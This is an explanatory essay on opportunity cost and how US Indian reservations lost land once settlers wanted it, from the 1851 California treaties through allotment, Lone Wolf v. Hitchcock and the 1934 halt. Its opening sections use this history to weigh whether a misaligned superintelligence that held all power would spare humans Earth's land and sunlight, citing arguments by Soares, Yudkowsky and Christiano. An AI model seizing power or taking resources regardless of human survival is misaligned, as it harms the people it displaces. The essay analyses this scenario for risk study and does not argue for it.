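# Resource opportunity cost: why reservations shrank, and whether an expanding AI economy would spare Earth for humans

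## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reservations are areas of land that a settler state recognises as set aside for an Indigenous nation. Many of them in North America shrank during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, often after settlers found a use for the land. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have raised a similar question about the future. If AI systems came to hold all the power on Earth, and their goals had nothing to do with human welfare, would they leave people the land, sunlight and tolerable temperatures they need? Some writers think they might, because this would take only a tiny part of the resources those systems could command. Others reply that the systems would still be giving something up. Both answers bear on a more general problem. A people without power lives on something that a stronger society may come to want, and it is not obvious what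 decides whether they keep it.

California in the 1850s is an example of this problem. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) describes how more than 100 nations there signed 18 treaties with the United States in 1851, ceding about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The US Senate declined to ratify the treaties, officials hid them, and the nations lost their land without compensation. John Weller, one of California's senators, explained the vote in 1852. He said the treaties had placed as many as six reservations in a single county, one of the best in the state for mining. Once digging there paid better than digging elsewhere, he argued, white miners would come, and "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders". This prediction suited Weller politically, since he answered to voters in a mining state,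 but his reasoning was economic. He expected the reservations to last only until someone could make more money on that land than elsewhere.

### Opportunity cost

Economists call what Weller had in mind opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use given up when a resource stays in its present use. In an encyclopedia entry on the term, Henderson adds that the word "opportunity" is strictly redundant, since the cost of using anything is what it could have done elsewhere.

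Suppose a valley yields $10,000 a year to the people who graze animals there, and a farmer from outside could clear $12,000 a year by growing wheat on it. The opportunity cost of leaving the valley as pasture is $12,000 a year. If a prospector then finds gold that would bring in $50,000 a year, the opportunity cost rises to $50,000 (not $62,000, because nobody can plough and mine the same ground at once), even though the grass, the herds and the herders have not changed.

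A government that leaves the valley alone spends no money, but it bears an opportunity cost because it forgoes the gold. Similarly, part of the cost of college is the wages a student could have earned instead. The size of the cost also depends on who is calculating it. The herders may think the valley is irreplaceable, but their attachment affects an outsider's calculation only if the outsider cares about it or the herders can make the valley expensive to take.

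The cost of war can sometimes discourage a government from seizing land. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war with Indigenous nations to please a few intruders on their land would cost other Americans a thousand times more in taxes than the settlements were worth. By then, according to Carlos and colleagues, the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it.

### Enclaves, reservations and an expanding AI economy

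An enclave is a bounded area left to a people who cannot defend it against the surrounding society. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy as, roughly, a group's ability to survive and pursue its plans even when others act against it. By that standard, the people of an enclave lack autonomy. They may live well for generations, but that is because the stronger society holds back or has not yet taken an interest.

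Reservations are the historical case. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs' *What is a federal Indian reservation?* gives the legal definition: land reserved as a permanent tribal homeland under a treaty or other agreement, an executive order, a statute or an administrative action, with the US government holding title in trust for the tribe. (In Canada and Kenya the word is "reserve".) The United States has about 326 reservations. The largest, the Navajo Nation's, covers 16 million acres, and the smallest is a 1.32-acre cemetery in California. Some are remnants of a nation's original territory, while others are places the government forced people to move to.

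The Congressional Research Service's *Tribal Lands* notes that land within a reservation's boundary can be held in several ways. The US government holds trust land for an Indigenous owner, and its sale is restricted. Fee simple land is ordinary private property that can be sold and taxed. An Indigenous nation can therefore lose land even if the reservation's boundary doesn't change. This happened on a large scale under allotment, the US policy of dividing common land into individual parcels.

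Ownership is also separate from sovereignty, the power to make and enforce law over a territory. Carlos and colleagues give the example of a Canadian who buys a house in the United States, which doesn't give Canada jurisdiction over it. Indigenous nations lost both ownership and sovereignty, though not always at the same time.

In the question about the future, the stronger party is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, whose goals are not those its makers intended. Such an AI need not be hostile. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers one that is indifferent to people and has other uses for the energy and matter they depend on. Weller's forecast did not require hatred either. There was plenty of hatred in California, where Carlos and colleagues record scalp bounties in 1859, but miners who simply wanted gold would have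 been enough to fulfill the forecast.

What such an AI might want from Earth depends on how large its economy becomes. Industrial expansion is the growth of an economy of robots, factories and computers that builds more of itself without human labour. *The industrial explosion* sketches a path to it in which AI first directs human workers, then runs factories staffed by robots, and eventually manufactures at very small scales. It estimates that the robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates a similar pace from standard data on US industry. The economy would then have a doubling time of about a year and grow roughly a thousandfold in ten years, by which time the AI might want land it previously had no use for.

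### Share, gain and motive

Arguments about whether the stronger party would spare an enclave often confuse three different quantities. We can distinguish them using the California treaties.

One idea is the enclave's share of the stronger party's total resources. This share depends on which total is used. The 8.5 million acres that the treaties would have left to the California nations were about a ninth of the land the treaties covered, but less than half of one percent of the contiguous United States. The share also falls as the stronger party's resources grow, even if the enclave keeps every acre.

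Another is the gain to whoever would take the next piece. From 1830 Congress passed laws allowing squatters on public land to buy 160 acres at the minimum price. An area of 8.5 million acres holds about 53,000 plots of that size. A single plot was negligible to the United States but was an entire farm for the family that got it. Such a family compares the plot with the next best one available, as Weller expected miners to do, and has no reason to compare it with the national total.

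Another idea is motive, which is how much anyone with power wants the enclave to survive, measured by what they would give up for it. Motive can be zero, or negative if someone powerful would give something up to be rid of the people living there. It can also belong to a third party, such as a government willing to send soldiers against its own citizens. Congress authorised this in 1807 to protect federal and Indian land from squatters, but according to Carlos and colleagues, the government rarely used the power.

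A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Let *g* be the taker's gain from the next piece of land, *c* the expense of taking it, and *p* the penalty that others with power would impose. A taker who cares only about the gain goes ahead when

*g* > *c* + *p*.

Motive enters through *p*. The enclave's share of total resources does not appear. That share matters when one party decides for the whole society and considers how much the society would give up by sparing the enclave. If the share is tiny, even a weak wish to preserve the enclave might be enough. This is the small-fraction argument for expecting a superintelligence to spare humans. But the argument fails if the party has no such wish and sparing the enclave means giving up anything at all.

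Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses all three quantities in a comment on Soares's post. On share, he guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion by killing humans. He also thinks that if powerful AI systems were fighting each other, one that developed a couple of days faster could end up with a much larger portion of the total, even though society as a whole would gain almost nothing from the hurry. The gain to a particular taker can therefore be large even when the share is minute. On motive, he argues that an AI would give up so few resources by sparing humans that even a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh them.

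Whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would keep them alive depends on the cost. A commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* gives the example of an AI that might be willing to pay a dollar for someone's survival, in an economy where keeping that person alive costs far more. Whether an AI would care even that much is disputed.

### The comparison with Native American land

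The post that prompted that discussion is also where the comparison with colonial history is most explicit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of attempts to build superintelligence, wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) to answer people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He points out that the billionaire Bernard Arnault will not give a stranger $77 merely because he has $170 billion, although $77 is about the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could give the money, but in Yudkowsky's view, whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. In the terms above, Yudkowsky objects to drawing a conclusion from share without considering motive.

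He then considers the reply that humans could support themselves through trade. People who make it tend to cite comparative advantage, David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the finding but denies that it applies here. It does not imply that Europeans who reached the Americas could always gain more from peaceful trade with Native Americans than from seizing their land. "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on", he writes. Ricardo's calculation is based on the assumption that both sides go on existing, and it compares trading with not trading, which leaves out the option of taking the weaker side's land.

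Yudkowsky's point is about what a theorem implies, and he gives no evidence about land prices or treaties. *Raid or Trade?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, discusses a 1994 article by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney. They found that treaties were frequent and battles few from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes over land. Many of the treaties were far from free bargains, and Carlos and colleagues place them on a spectrum from mutually beneficial exchange to outright theft. This mixed record is consistent with Yudkowsky's claim, which is only that trade was not *always* more profitable. A stronger claim, that taking was always more profitable, would be harder to reconcile with the decades in which the US government preferred to buy.

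Other writers on AI have used related cases. Soares uses the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars could do their work, and *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* mentions posts by Daniel Kokotajlo that treat the Spanish conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover.

Any such comparison has to account for the fact that Indigenous nations were, and are, political actors, whereas the AI scenario assumes that humans have no power left. Carlos and colleagues argue that the balance of power favoured Indigenous nations in the first years of the United States. The Cherokee Nation took Georgia to the Supreme Court in 1831. When officials pressed Indigenous communities in Michigan to move west later that decade, only 651 of at least 7,600 people went, and some of those who stayed bought land at public sales with money saved from treaty payments. Most nations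 had lost much of their ability to enforce treaties by the end of the century, so "enclave" describes a reservation of 1890 much better than Indigenous territory in 1790. But the nations did not disappear. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Indian Entities Recognized by and Eligible To Receive Services* (2026) lists 575 tribal entities that deal with the United States government to government, including the Lumbee Tribe of North Carolina, which Congress recognised in December 2025.

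On the other side of the comparison, nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so estimates of what one would take from Earth rest on physics and economic reasoning rather than past cases. Binder reported in August 2026 that AI systems were producing original proofs of long-open mathematical problems and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. He still made his forecast of industrial growth conditional on AI becoming able to do the cognitive work that humans do.

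## How reservations lost land once settlers wanted it

Indigenous nations in the United States held about 138 million acres in 1887, an area slightly larger than France. By 1934 they held about 48 million, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Most of the land changed hands through acts of Congress, signed agreements and ordinary deeds of sale. John Weller had expected miners to take the reservations because the army could not keep them out, and intruders did play a part in the decades after he spoke.

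### How demand reached the reservations

Many reservations began as land the US government had little use for. The economists Allen and Leonard argue in *Late Homesteading* (2021) that before about 1870 the government mostly wanted rights of passage to the coast, sites for forts and particular areas for homesteads. It conceded huge tracts in return because it valued them little and lacked the power to confiscate them.

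The Great Sioux Reservation, in what is now South Dakota, fits this description. The Lakota leaders Red Cloud and Crazy Horse had led successful raids along the Bozeman Trail. According to Neville and Anderson (2013), in *The Diminishment of the Great Sioux Reservation*, these raids were a large part of why the government agreed to the treaty of 1868. As a safeguard, the treaty made any later cession of the reservation invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

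Land like this then became more valuable for reasons that had little to do with the people living on it. Railways let farmers sell grain in distant cities. Nearby settlement brought towns and buyers, and used up the free land outside the reservation. *History of Public Land Law Development* describes how, after settlers filled Texas and Kansas, railroads and other interests wanted the land between them in Indian Territory (now part of Oklahoma). In 1889 the government persuaded the Creeks and Seminoles to give up part of it. An estimated 50,000 people raced to claim farms there, and several more land runs followed in the 1890s.

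In Dakota, the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railroad wanted to build from Chamberlain, on the Missouri River, across the Great Sioux Reservation to the Black Hills, which the Sioux had already lost after a gold rush. According to Bland's *A History of the Sioux Agreement* (1888), the right of way was worth little without farmers along the line, and the company also stood to profit from selling town sites. Bland campaigned against the cession, so his account of the company's motives is partisan. But the railroad's interest also appears in President Benjamin Harrison's later proclamation opening the land to settlers, which protected the company's agreements over its right of way and station grounds.

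Territorial officials passed these demands on to Washington. According to *Section 3*, part of a North Dakota Studies course on state history, Governor Gilbert Pierce of Dakota Territory asked in his 1885 report for reservations to be divided, which he expected would shrink them and supply more public land.

Some settlers moved onto reservation land before Congress acted. In February 1885 President Chester Arthur was about to open reservation land across the river from Chamberlain, and lawyers telegraphed the news to their clients in the town a day early. That night, Bland writes, a large number of people crossed the river with houses already framed. President Grover Cleveland revoked Arthur's order in April and gave the settlers sixty days to leave, but nobody forced them out. They were still there in 1888, when Congress passed a bill giving them first claim to the land.

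Elsewhere, treaties made it awkward to take land outright. Congress stopped making treaties with Indigenous nations in 1871 but left the existing ones in force, including the clauses that required consent. A law dividing reservations into family farms could open much of the land to settlers while leaving each family some of it.

### The General Allotment Act

Congress passed the General Allotment Act, also known as the Dawes Act, on February 8, 1887. Officials had already made 7,673 individual allotments under treaties and special acts, according to historian E. A. Schwartz's essay *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (Native American Documents Project, 2023). The new act's main change was to let the president impose allotment on a reservation whether or not its people wanted it.

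The head of each family received 160 acres. Single people over 18 and orphans under 18 each received 80 acres, and other children received 40. Parcels were twice as large where the land was suitable only for grazing. People could choose their own parcels, and the government's agent on the reservation chose for anyone who refused. In 1891 Congress changed the amount to 80 acres for every adult, which gave married women land of their own.

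Under section 5 of the act, the United States would hold each allotment for 25 years "in trust for the sole use and benefit" of the recipient or the recipient's heirs. During that time the recipient could not sell the land, and local governments could not tax it. The recipient would then get full ownership (fee simple).

Any land left after allotment was surplus. The government could negotiate to buy it once everyone had a parcel, or sooner if the president thought that best for the tribe. The government then had to reserve any of the purchased land that was fit for farming for settlers, in 160-acre tracts, and each settler received title after living there for five years. The act required the tribe's consent to a sale, though *History of Public Land Law Development* notes that "the West had ways of convincing Indians that their surplus lands should be sold".

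Allotment could leave most of a reservation as surplus. Suppose a reservation of two million acres has 1,000 families, each with two parents and three young children. Under the original schedule, a family would receive 160 acres for its head and 40 for each child, or 280 acres. Allotment would use 280,000 acres and leave 1.72 million, or 86 percent of the reservation, as surplus. If the whole reservation were grazing land and every parcel doubled, the surplus would still be 1.44 million acres. The schedule made no allowance for hunting or for children not yet born.

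The Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole nations opposed the act strongly enough to be exempted at first, but Congress pushed them into allotment with further laws in 1893 and 1896.

### Why reformers and land-seekers backed the same law

Many campaigners for allotment believed they were helping Native Americans. They thought Native Americans would prosper only by living as white Americans did, and that common ownership was holding them back. Dawes told a conference of reformers at Lake Mohonk, New York, in 1885 that people who held land in common had no reason to make their homes better than their neighbours'. He said they lacked selfishness, which was "at the bottom of civilization". According to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, supporters expected individual farms to lead to assimilation, after which the government would no longer need to oversee Native Americans'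 welfare. The anthropologist Alice Fletcher compared the act to Magna Carta, then went to Idaho to carry it out among the Nez Perce, who strongly resisted.

Schwartz cites the historian Francis Paul Prucha, who thought that eastern humanitarians had pushed the act through Congress partly as a defensive measure, because they feared the government could not hold settlers back. If it could not, a family with its own title might at least keep a farm, while a nation relying on a treaty might lose everything. William Hare, the Episcopal bishop of South Dakota, made a similar argument to a House committee in 1886. He disliked parts of the bill to divide the Great Sioux Reservation but would accept it, because he thought the people of Dakota would not tolerate the reservation peaceably for much longer. Weller had made much the same forecast about California, but on behalf of the miners.

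Land-seekers did not need to share the reformers' beliefs, because the reformers' plan would produce the surplus land they wanted. Frederick Hoxie, another historian Schwartz cites, argued that neither group could have passed a new land policy alone and that "self-interest meshed with idealism". The economist Leonard Carlson found that settlers' demand predicted which reservations the government chose for allotment better than the reformers' aims did. He thought outside economic interests had used an open-ended policy for their own ends, but he did not conclude that the whole programme had been a disguised land grab.

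Schwartz is more sceptical, at least about the reformers' interest in farming. In the 48 pages of minutes from the 1886 Lake Mohonk conference, farming comes up only once in the discussion of the bill, when someone asked Dawes whether the new landowners would receive seed and tools, and he did not know. The government's own annual reports listed each reservation's population and tillable land, and on most reservations allotment would require far more land than was tillable. On 28 reservations and similar units where the allotments exceeded the tillable land, the area that Native Americans farmed fell by more than a sixth between 1887 and 1904, and their grain production fell by almost half. On 13 units with enough tillable land, the farmed area nearly doubled.

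This evidence makes it hard to believe that the reformers had planned seriously for farming, but it does not show that they were insincere about assimilation. They wanted to turn the members of a nation into individual citizens, which left no place for reservations, so their concern for Native Americans did little to protect the land. Senator Henry Teller of Colorado warned in 1881 that allotment would strip Native Americans of their land and make them "vagabonds on the face of the earth". The National Indian Defense Association, to which Bland belonged, wanted to let Native Americans decide whether to divide their land.

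### The break-up of the Great Sioux Reservation

The Sioux had a treaty that required three-quarters of their men to approve any cession, and they used it successfully for several years. In 1882 the government sent commissioners to ask for about 11 million acres, half of the reservation, in exchange for 25,000 cows and 1,000 bulls. The cattle were worth at most nine cents per acre. Bland says the commissioners didn't tell the Sioux they would be giving up any land. They described the agreement as a division of the reservation among its tribes, with a title for each.

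Senators investigated in 1883 and found that the commissioners had used threats and misrepresentation. Only 430 of the 28,000 people had signed, and the Senate rejected the agreement. Dawes, one of the investigators, objected to the fraud but evidently not to the cession itself. He then introduced his own bill to divide the reservation along the same lines, adding a $1 million fund for the Sioux.

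His bill failed repeatedly in the House of Representatives. A similar bill became law in April 1888. It set a price of 50 cents an acre and required the consent of the Sioux, so new commissioners went to collect signatures. Speakers from the Cheyenne River Agency replied that the government's standard price for such land was $1.25 an acre and that nobody had consulted them before setting a lower one. The *New York Tribune* reported that the commissioners warned the Sioux that the United States might steal the land if they refused to sell, but the Sioux still refused.

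Congress tried again on March 2, 1889, with *An act to divide a portion of the reservation of the Sioux*, which created six separate reservations: Pine Ridge, Rosebud, Standing Rock, Cheyenne River, Lower Brule and Crow Creek. The terms were somewhat better than those of the General Allotment Act. Heads of families would receive 320 acres instead of 160, and the government needed the consent of a majority of a tribe's adults to impose allotment, except in the case of orphans. But the Sioux first had to give up the rest of the old reservation.

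This time the commissioners, who included General George Crook, got the signatures they needed. Harrison, in his *Message to Congress Reporting on the Great Sioux Reservation* (1890), reported that more than three-quarters of the adults had consented. He acknowledged that they had accepted the act as the commissioners explained it, and he urged Congress to honour those explanations. But according to North Dakota Studies' *Section 6*, the government's agent at Standing Rock, James McLaughlin, put the men there under great pressure to sign, and about half of those over 18 did. General Nelson Miles later told Dawes that the Sioux had received nothing for the land and were living on half or two-thirds rations.

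Neville and Anderson put the Sioux reservation at about 60 million acres under an 1851 treaty. By the 1880s it covered about 22 million, if the 11 million acres that the commissioners sought in 1882 were half of what remained. According to North Dakota Studies, the 1889 act opened 9 million acres to settlers, somewhat less than the government had originally wanted. That would have left the Sioux about 13 million acres, or about 11 million if they lost the full half.

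The new reservations' boundaries did not last long. The act described each reservation as permanent but also set out how unallotted land could be sold. Standing Rock shrank from about 2 million acres in 1889 to about 1 million in 1908, after the government opened the reservation's surplus land to settlement. Neville and Anderson date the sales of surplus land on the reservations west of the Missouri to between 1904 and 1915. By then Congress no longer needed the tribes' consent.

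### *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*

The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tribes shared a reservation in what is now southwestern Oklahoma. An 1867 treaty protected it with the same three-quarters rule that the Sioux had. In October 1892 federal commissioners obtained 456 signatures on an agreement to allot the land and sell the surplus for $2 million. The surplus included about 2.15 million acres suitable for farming or grazing, so the price was less than a dollar an acre.

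The local agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men, which would make 456 signatures enough. The tribes soon objected that the interpreters had misled them and that too few men had signed. When the Senate asked about this in 1899, the Secretary of the Interior consulted a payment roll from early 1893 and found 639 men aged 21 or over. On that count, the agreement was 23 signatures short. The tribes also told Congress that their climate was too dry for reliable crops and that they would need more land to graze cattle.

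A House committee attached the agreement to a bill about a different reservation, Fort Hall in Idaho, without changing the bill's title. Congress passed the bill in June 1900. It set aside 480,000 acres of common grazing land in response to one of the complaints, but did not ask the tribes to approve the amended terms.

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in June 1901, arguing that Congress had taken property without due process of law. The courts refused to halt the opening of the land to settlers while they considered his case, and it went ahead that August. Officials offered about 13,000 tracts by lottery instead of holding a land run.

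The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* on January 5, 1903. Justice Edward White wrote that Congress had always held full authority over tribal property and could break a treaty with an Indigenous nation by passing a later law. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the signatures were sufficient or whether the interpreters had lied. White described the sale as "a mere change in the form of investment". The Court would presume that Congress had acted in good faith, and the tribes would have to ask Congress to remedy any injury.

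Before this decision, a tribe could hope that a court would enforce a consent clause against Congress. Afterwards, Congress could dispose of surplus land without the tribe's signatures, so the expense of taking land (*c* in the earlier inequality) fell. The Sioux had blocked the sale of half their reservation for seven years by withholding signatures, but a tribe whose reservation was opened after 1903 could do this only if Congress allowed it.

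Settlement also made the losses hard to reverse. Allen and Leonard count 3.1 million homesteads in sixteen western states and find that 78 percent date from after 1890, when military resistance had largely ended. They argue that the government used these late homesteads to protect itself against lawsuits. Once families had built houses and towns on disputed land, a tribe that won in court could expect money but not the land. They also find that late homesteading was concentrated on the land most open to legal challenge. That pattern fits their explanation, but it does not by itself prove what Congress intended.

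### The Burke Act and the sale of allotments

Allotments were supposed to be safer than surplus land because their owners could not sell them for 25 years. Congress began to weaken this protection well before the 25 years were over. According to nativeland.info's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations*, a 1902 act allowed heirs to sell inherited allotments with the approval of the Secretary of the Interior.

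The Burke Act of May 8, 1906 went further by letting the Secretary give an owner fee simple title at any time if he was satisfied that the person was "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". The restrictions on selling, mortgaging and taxing the land ended as soon as he issued the title. Owners had previously become citizens when they received their allotments, but the act delayed citizenship until they had fee simple title.

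In 1907 Congress also let people whom officials considered not competent sell their land, on terms set by the Secretary of the Interior. Land could therefore leave trust whether or not officials judged its owner competent.

Owners with fee simple title now had to pay property tax, which was unfamiliar to most of them. Some lost their farms because they could not pay it, and many sold because they were poor. According to Neville and Anderson, the Office of Indian Affairs acknowledged that most of those who received title wanted to sell at once. The superintendent at Pine Ridge still recommended in 1913 giving owners title to part of their land, reasoning that they might learn something even if they squandered the proceeds. A superintendent on the Omaha reservation in Nebraska estimated that 80 percent of those who had received title had little or nothing to show for it.

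Buying land from individual owners was much easier than obtaining a cession, because a buyer needed only one owner who was short of money, not a commission, an act of Congress or the agreement of a tribe. Land inside the reservation passed to outsiders parcel by parcel, leaving a mixture of Native and non-Native holdings that people in Indian country call checkerboarding. The 1887 act protected Native owners through the trust period, which Congress relaxed within twenty years. By then, settlers already held much of the surplus land.

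### How much land went through each channel

Sources disagree slightly about how much land was lost. FEMA says reservations shrank from 138 million acres to 48 million, a loss of 90 million. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* gives a loss of more than 86 million, which would leave about 52 million, the figure other sources use. TIME magazine reported 47 million in 1934. None of them explains the difference. They may have counted at different dates or included different land, but the gap between 48 and 52 million is only about three percent of the 1887 total. Schwartz, using government reports, gives 136.4 million acres in 1887 and 72.7 million in 1920. The 1920 figure is far above TIME's 47 million, so the losses continued well after the main land rushes.

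The most detailed breakdown is in Wilson's 1935 government report, *Indian Land Tenure, Economic Status, and Population Trends*. Nativeland.info reproduces its figures for surplus land. The last row below is what remains after subtracting those figures from a total loss of 90 million acres.

| How the land was lost, 1887–1934 | Acres | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surplus land ceded to the United States | 38 million | 42% |
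| Surplus land opened to homesteaders | 22 million | 24% |
| Mostly allotments sold or lost after leaving trust | about 30 million | 33% |

Ceded land generally left the reservation. Land opened to homesteaders could remain inside the boundary, and the tribe was supposed to be paid as settlers claimed it. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* gives the same combined figure of 60 million acres for surplus land. The estimate for allotments is less certain. It would be about 26 million acres if Native Americans still held 52 million in 1934, and it probably includes some land that Wilson classed as miscellaneous.

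Surplus land thus accounts for about two-thirds of the loss, but the General Allotment Act did not necessarily cause all of it. Schwartz examined 47 reservations and similar units that the government had not allotted by 1904. As a group, they had lost more than 37 percent of their land since 1887, even though some were created during that period. Congress had other ways to open land if enough people wanted it, so without the act settlers would probably have obtained much of the same land, though perhaps more slowly.

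### The halt in 1934

By the late 1920s, allotment was hard to defend even by its own goals. The Meriam Report, a 1928 survey of reservation conditions, was highly critical, and Carlson later used it to show that allotment had failed to produce self-supporting farmers. John Collier, who became Commissioner of Indian Affairs in 1933, blamed the policy for severe poverty and the loss of more than 90 million acres.

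The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, also called the Wheeler-Howard Act, ended allotment, curtailed the granting of fee simple title, and allowed tribes that organised governments under it to block sales of tribal land. This stopped most of the losses, but the Act may not have been the only cause. Allen and Leonard note that homesteading on public land also effectively ended in 1934, with very few claims afterwards, so settlers lost their usual way of claiming surplus land.

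Congress was much more willing to stop taking land than to return it. In 1935 the National Resources Board, a federal planning agency, recommended spending $103 million to buy 25 million acres for Native Americans. White ranchers objected, and Congress approved $5 million, which bought about 400,000 acres. The government also restored about 620,000 acres of unsold surplus land, and tribes bought about 270,000 acres with their own money. These additions totaled about 1.3 million acres, less than 2 percent of the land tribes had lost since 1887.

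## Whether land value predicts which reservations shrank

Settlers wanted the land that the Sioux, Kiowa, Comanche and Apache lost, but judging how much the land's value mattered requires a comparison with reservations that attracted fewer settlers. If opportunity cost explains the losses, reservations with good soil and rain should have lost more land, or lost it sooner, than reservations in the desert. Good farmland raises the taker's gain (*g* in the earlier inequality), so taking it should be worthwhile more often.

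The main statistical studies of the allotment era track when the government allotted reservations rather than how many acres each one lost. The timing of allotment is a reasonable substitute for land loss because allotment made so much land available to settlers, but the unallotted reservations that Schwartz examined also shrank.

### Which reservations the government allotted first

*Indians, Bureaucrats, and Land* (Carlson 1981) compares two accounts of how the government chose reservations for allotment. In the guardianship model, the Office of Indian Affairs tried to look after Native Americans' interests. In the demand model, farmers, ranchers and merchants near a reservation pressed for allotment because they expected to buy or lease the land cheaply. According to Sutton's 1981 review of the book, the Office tried to delay or avoid allotting many reservations but gave way under pressure.

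Carlson's statistics fit the demand model. Comparing states, he found that the government allotted reservations earlier where the population was growing faster and more rain fell. Gregg and Cooper (2010), in *The Political Economy of American Indian Allotment Revisited*, note that he also linked allotment to farm prices that were high relative to farmers' costs. A growing population includes more people looking for farms, and a farm with enough rain is worth more, especially when crops sell well.

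A state is a crude unit, though. Washington has rainforest near the coast and near-desert inland, so its average rainfall is a poor guide to conditions on any one reservation. There are also few states to compare, and the fast-growing ones may have differed from the others in railways or politics.

In *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty*, Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2020) compared individual reservations instead. They traced reservation boundaries from an 1885 map, made two years before the General Allotment Act, and combined them with data on soil and on spring and summer rainfall to calculate the share of each reservation that was prime farmland.

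The old map matters because today's boundaries leave out much of the land that reservations lost. Modern crop yields might make the land that settlers took look better simply because settlers had fertilised it for a century. The soil ratings are less prone to this problem because they depend mostly on the structure of the soil, which farming changes much less.

Leonard and colleagues found that the government promoted private title and non-Native settlement where the land was good. It tended to leave the poorest reservations unallotted, while the best land passed fully into private ownership. Reservations with middling land often ended up with mixed ownership. *Land Tenure and Other Institutional Barriers Limit Native American Agriculture*, an article in the magazine *Choices*, describes the share of prime land as highly correlated with the speed of allotment.

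This is better evidence than a comparison of states, but nobody assigned soil to nations at random. Good farmland may have been closer to railways and growing towns, and researchers can adjust for these influences only where they have records. A nation's skill in resisting officials, or a senator's obligations to local ranchers, is much harder to measure.

Starting in 1885 also leaves out how the government chose reservation land before then. A Hoover Institution essay cites a 2014 study by the economist Christian Dippel showing that the government forced tribes onto reservations it thought had no gold or silver. Officials had therefore kept some of the most valuable land out of the reservations before Congress passed the General Allotment Act.

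The law also changed during allotment, along with land value. Gregg and Cooper report that the government allotted roughly 6 million acres before 1904 and more than 15 million from 1904 to 1920. The increase followed *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, which removed the need for tribal consent. One would expect such an increase if the expense of taking land (*c*) had been limiting allotment. But demand for land was also strong until about 1920, so the decision probably doesn't account for the whole increase.

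### Settlement and land transfers before allotment

Carlos and colleagues assembled decade-by-decade figures on land cessions, treaties, reservations and population density for the period before 1871. They found that even light settlement in neighbouring areas sped up the transfer of Indigenous land, so the pressure began well before settlers had filled those areas.

Nearby settlement could have this effect in two ways. It made the land more valuable by bringing roads and customers closer, and it made the land easier to take because settlers could call on soldiers or form their own militias. Population density alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

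Carlos and colleagues put more weight on power. They argue that the United States had less and less to lose if negotiations failed, so Indigenous nations had to accept worse terms. Rising land value alone would not explain those terms. It should have helped the nations obtain better treaties, because an owner who is free to refuse can usually get a better price when more people want the land.

Losing land could also lead to further losses. Carlos and colleagues explain that a smaller territory made it harder for a nation to enforce its own norms and could split the nation apart. A treaty with one nation could weaken others that had not signed it, and the newly acquired land brought settlers closer to the next nation's border.

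Cause and effect are hard to separate here because settlers encouraged cessions and cessions also brought settlers. Some people moved early because they expected the government to open land. The crowd that crossed the river near Chamberlain with houses already framed is a later example. A correlation between settlement and land loss may therefore include some settlement that the loss caused. The correlation is still strong evidence that the two advanced together, and the treaty terms suggest that rising land values were only part of the reason.

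### How much land nations lost, and what kind

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) covers a much longer period. It uses treaties, court records, tribal archives and other sources to compare each tribe's earliest documented lands in the contiguous United States with its present-day lands. Tribes had a documented presence across about 7.0 million square kilometres. Today they have a formally recognised presence in about 427,000, a reduction of 93.9 percent.

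Farrell and colleagues also give a figure of 98.9 percent, calculated by adding up every tribe's territory separately, so a valley used by three tribes counts three times. The historical total reaches almost 55 million square kilometres, nearly eight times the area of the land itself. The 93.9 percent figure better measures how much of the country Indigenous peoples lost, while the higher one also reflects the loss of shared territory.

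Neither figure measures ownership. The present-day total is about 105 million acres, more than twice what Native Americans held in 1934, because it includes statistical areas in Oklahoma and elsewhere where other people own much of the land. Farrell and colleagues mapped the historical data by county, so a tribe with land in one corner of a county counts as present throughout it. This could make the reduction look larger, although gaps in the records make it look smaller.

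Even with these uncertainties, the losses were enormous. About 42 percent of the tribes in the data have no federally or state-recognised land today. Among the tribes that do have such land, it averages 2.6 percent of their historical area, and the median is 0.4 percent.

The comparison of land quality gives a more complicated picture:

| Characteristic | Present-day lands compared with historical lands |
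| --- | --- |
| Annual precipitation | nearly 23% lower |
| Days above 100°F (38°C) | about 1.8 more per year |
| Chance of lying above an oil or gas basin | 19% lower |
| Elevation | nearly 21% lower |
| Ruggedness of the terrain | 29% lower |
| Organic carbon in the soil | no clear difference |

The drier climate fits the opportunity-cost explanation, but the flatter, lower terrain does not, because such land is easier to farm, other things being equal. Farrell and colleagues suggest that the historical territories were large enough to include many high mountains, which the federal government now manages. The nations' remaining land could then be flatter on average even if settlers had taken the best farmland.

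Modern measures of value can show what nations lost, but not why they lost it. The government was already moving eastern nations west in the 1830s, and the earliest wells in the data date from 1859, so the result for oil and gas does not show that officials were after oil. Settlers may have wanted the land for other reasons and acquired the oil by accident.

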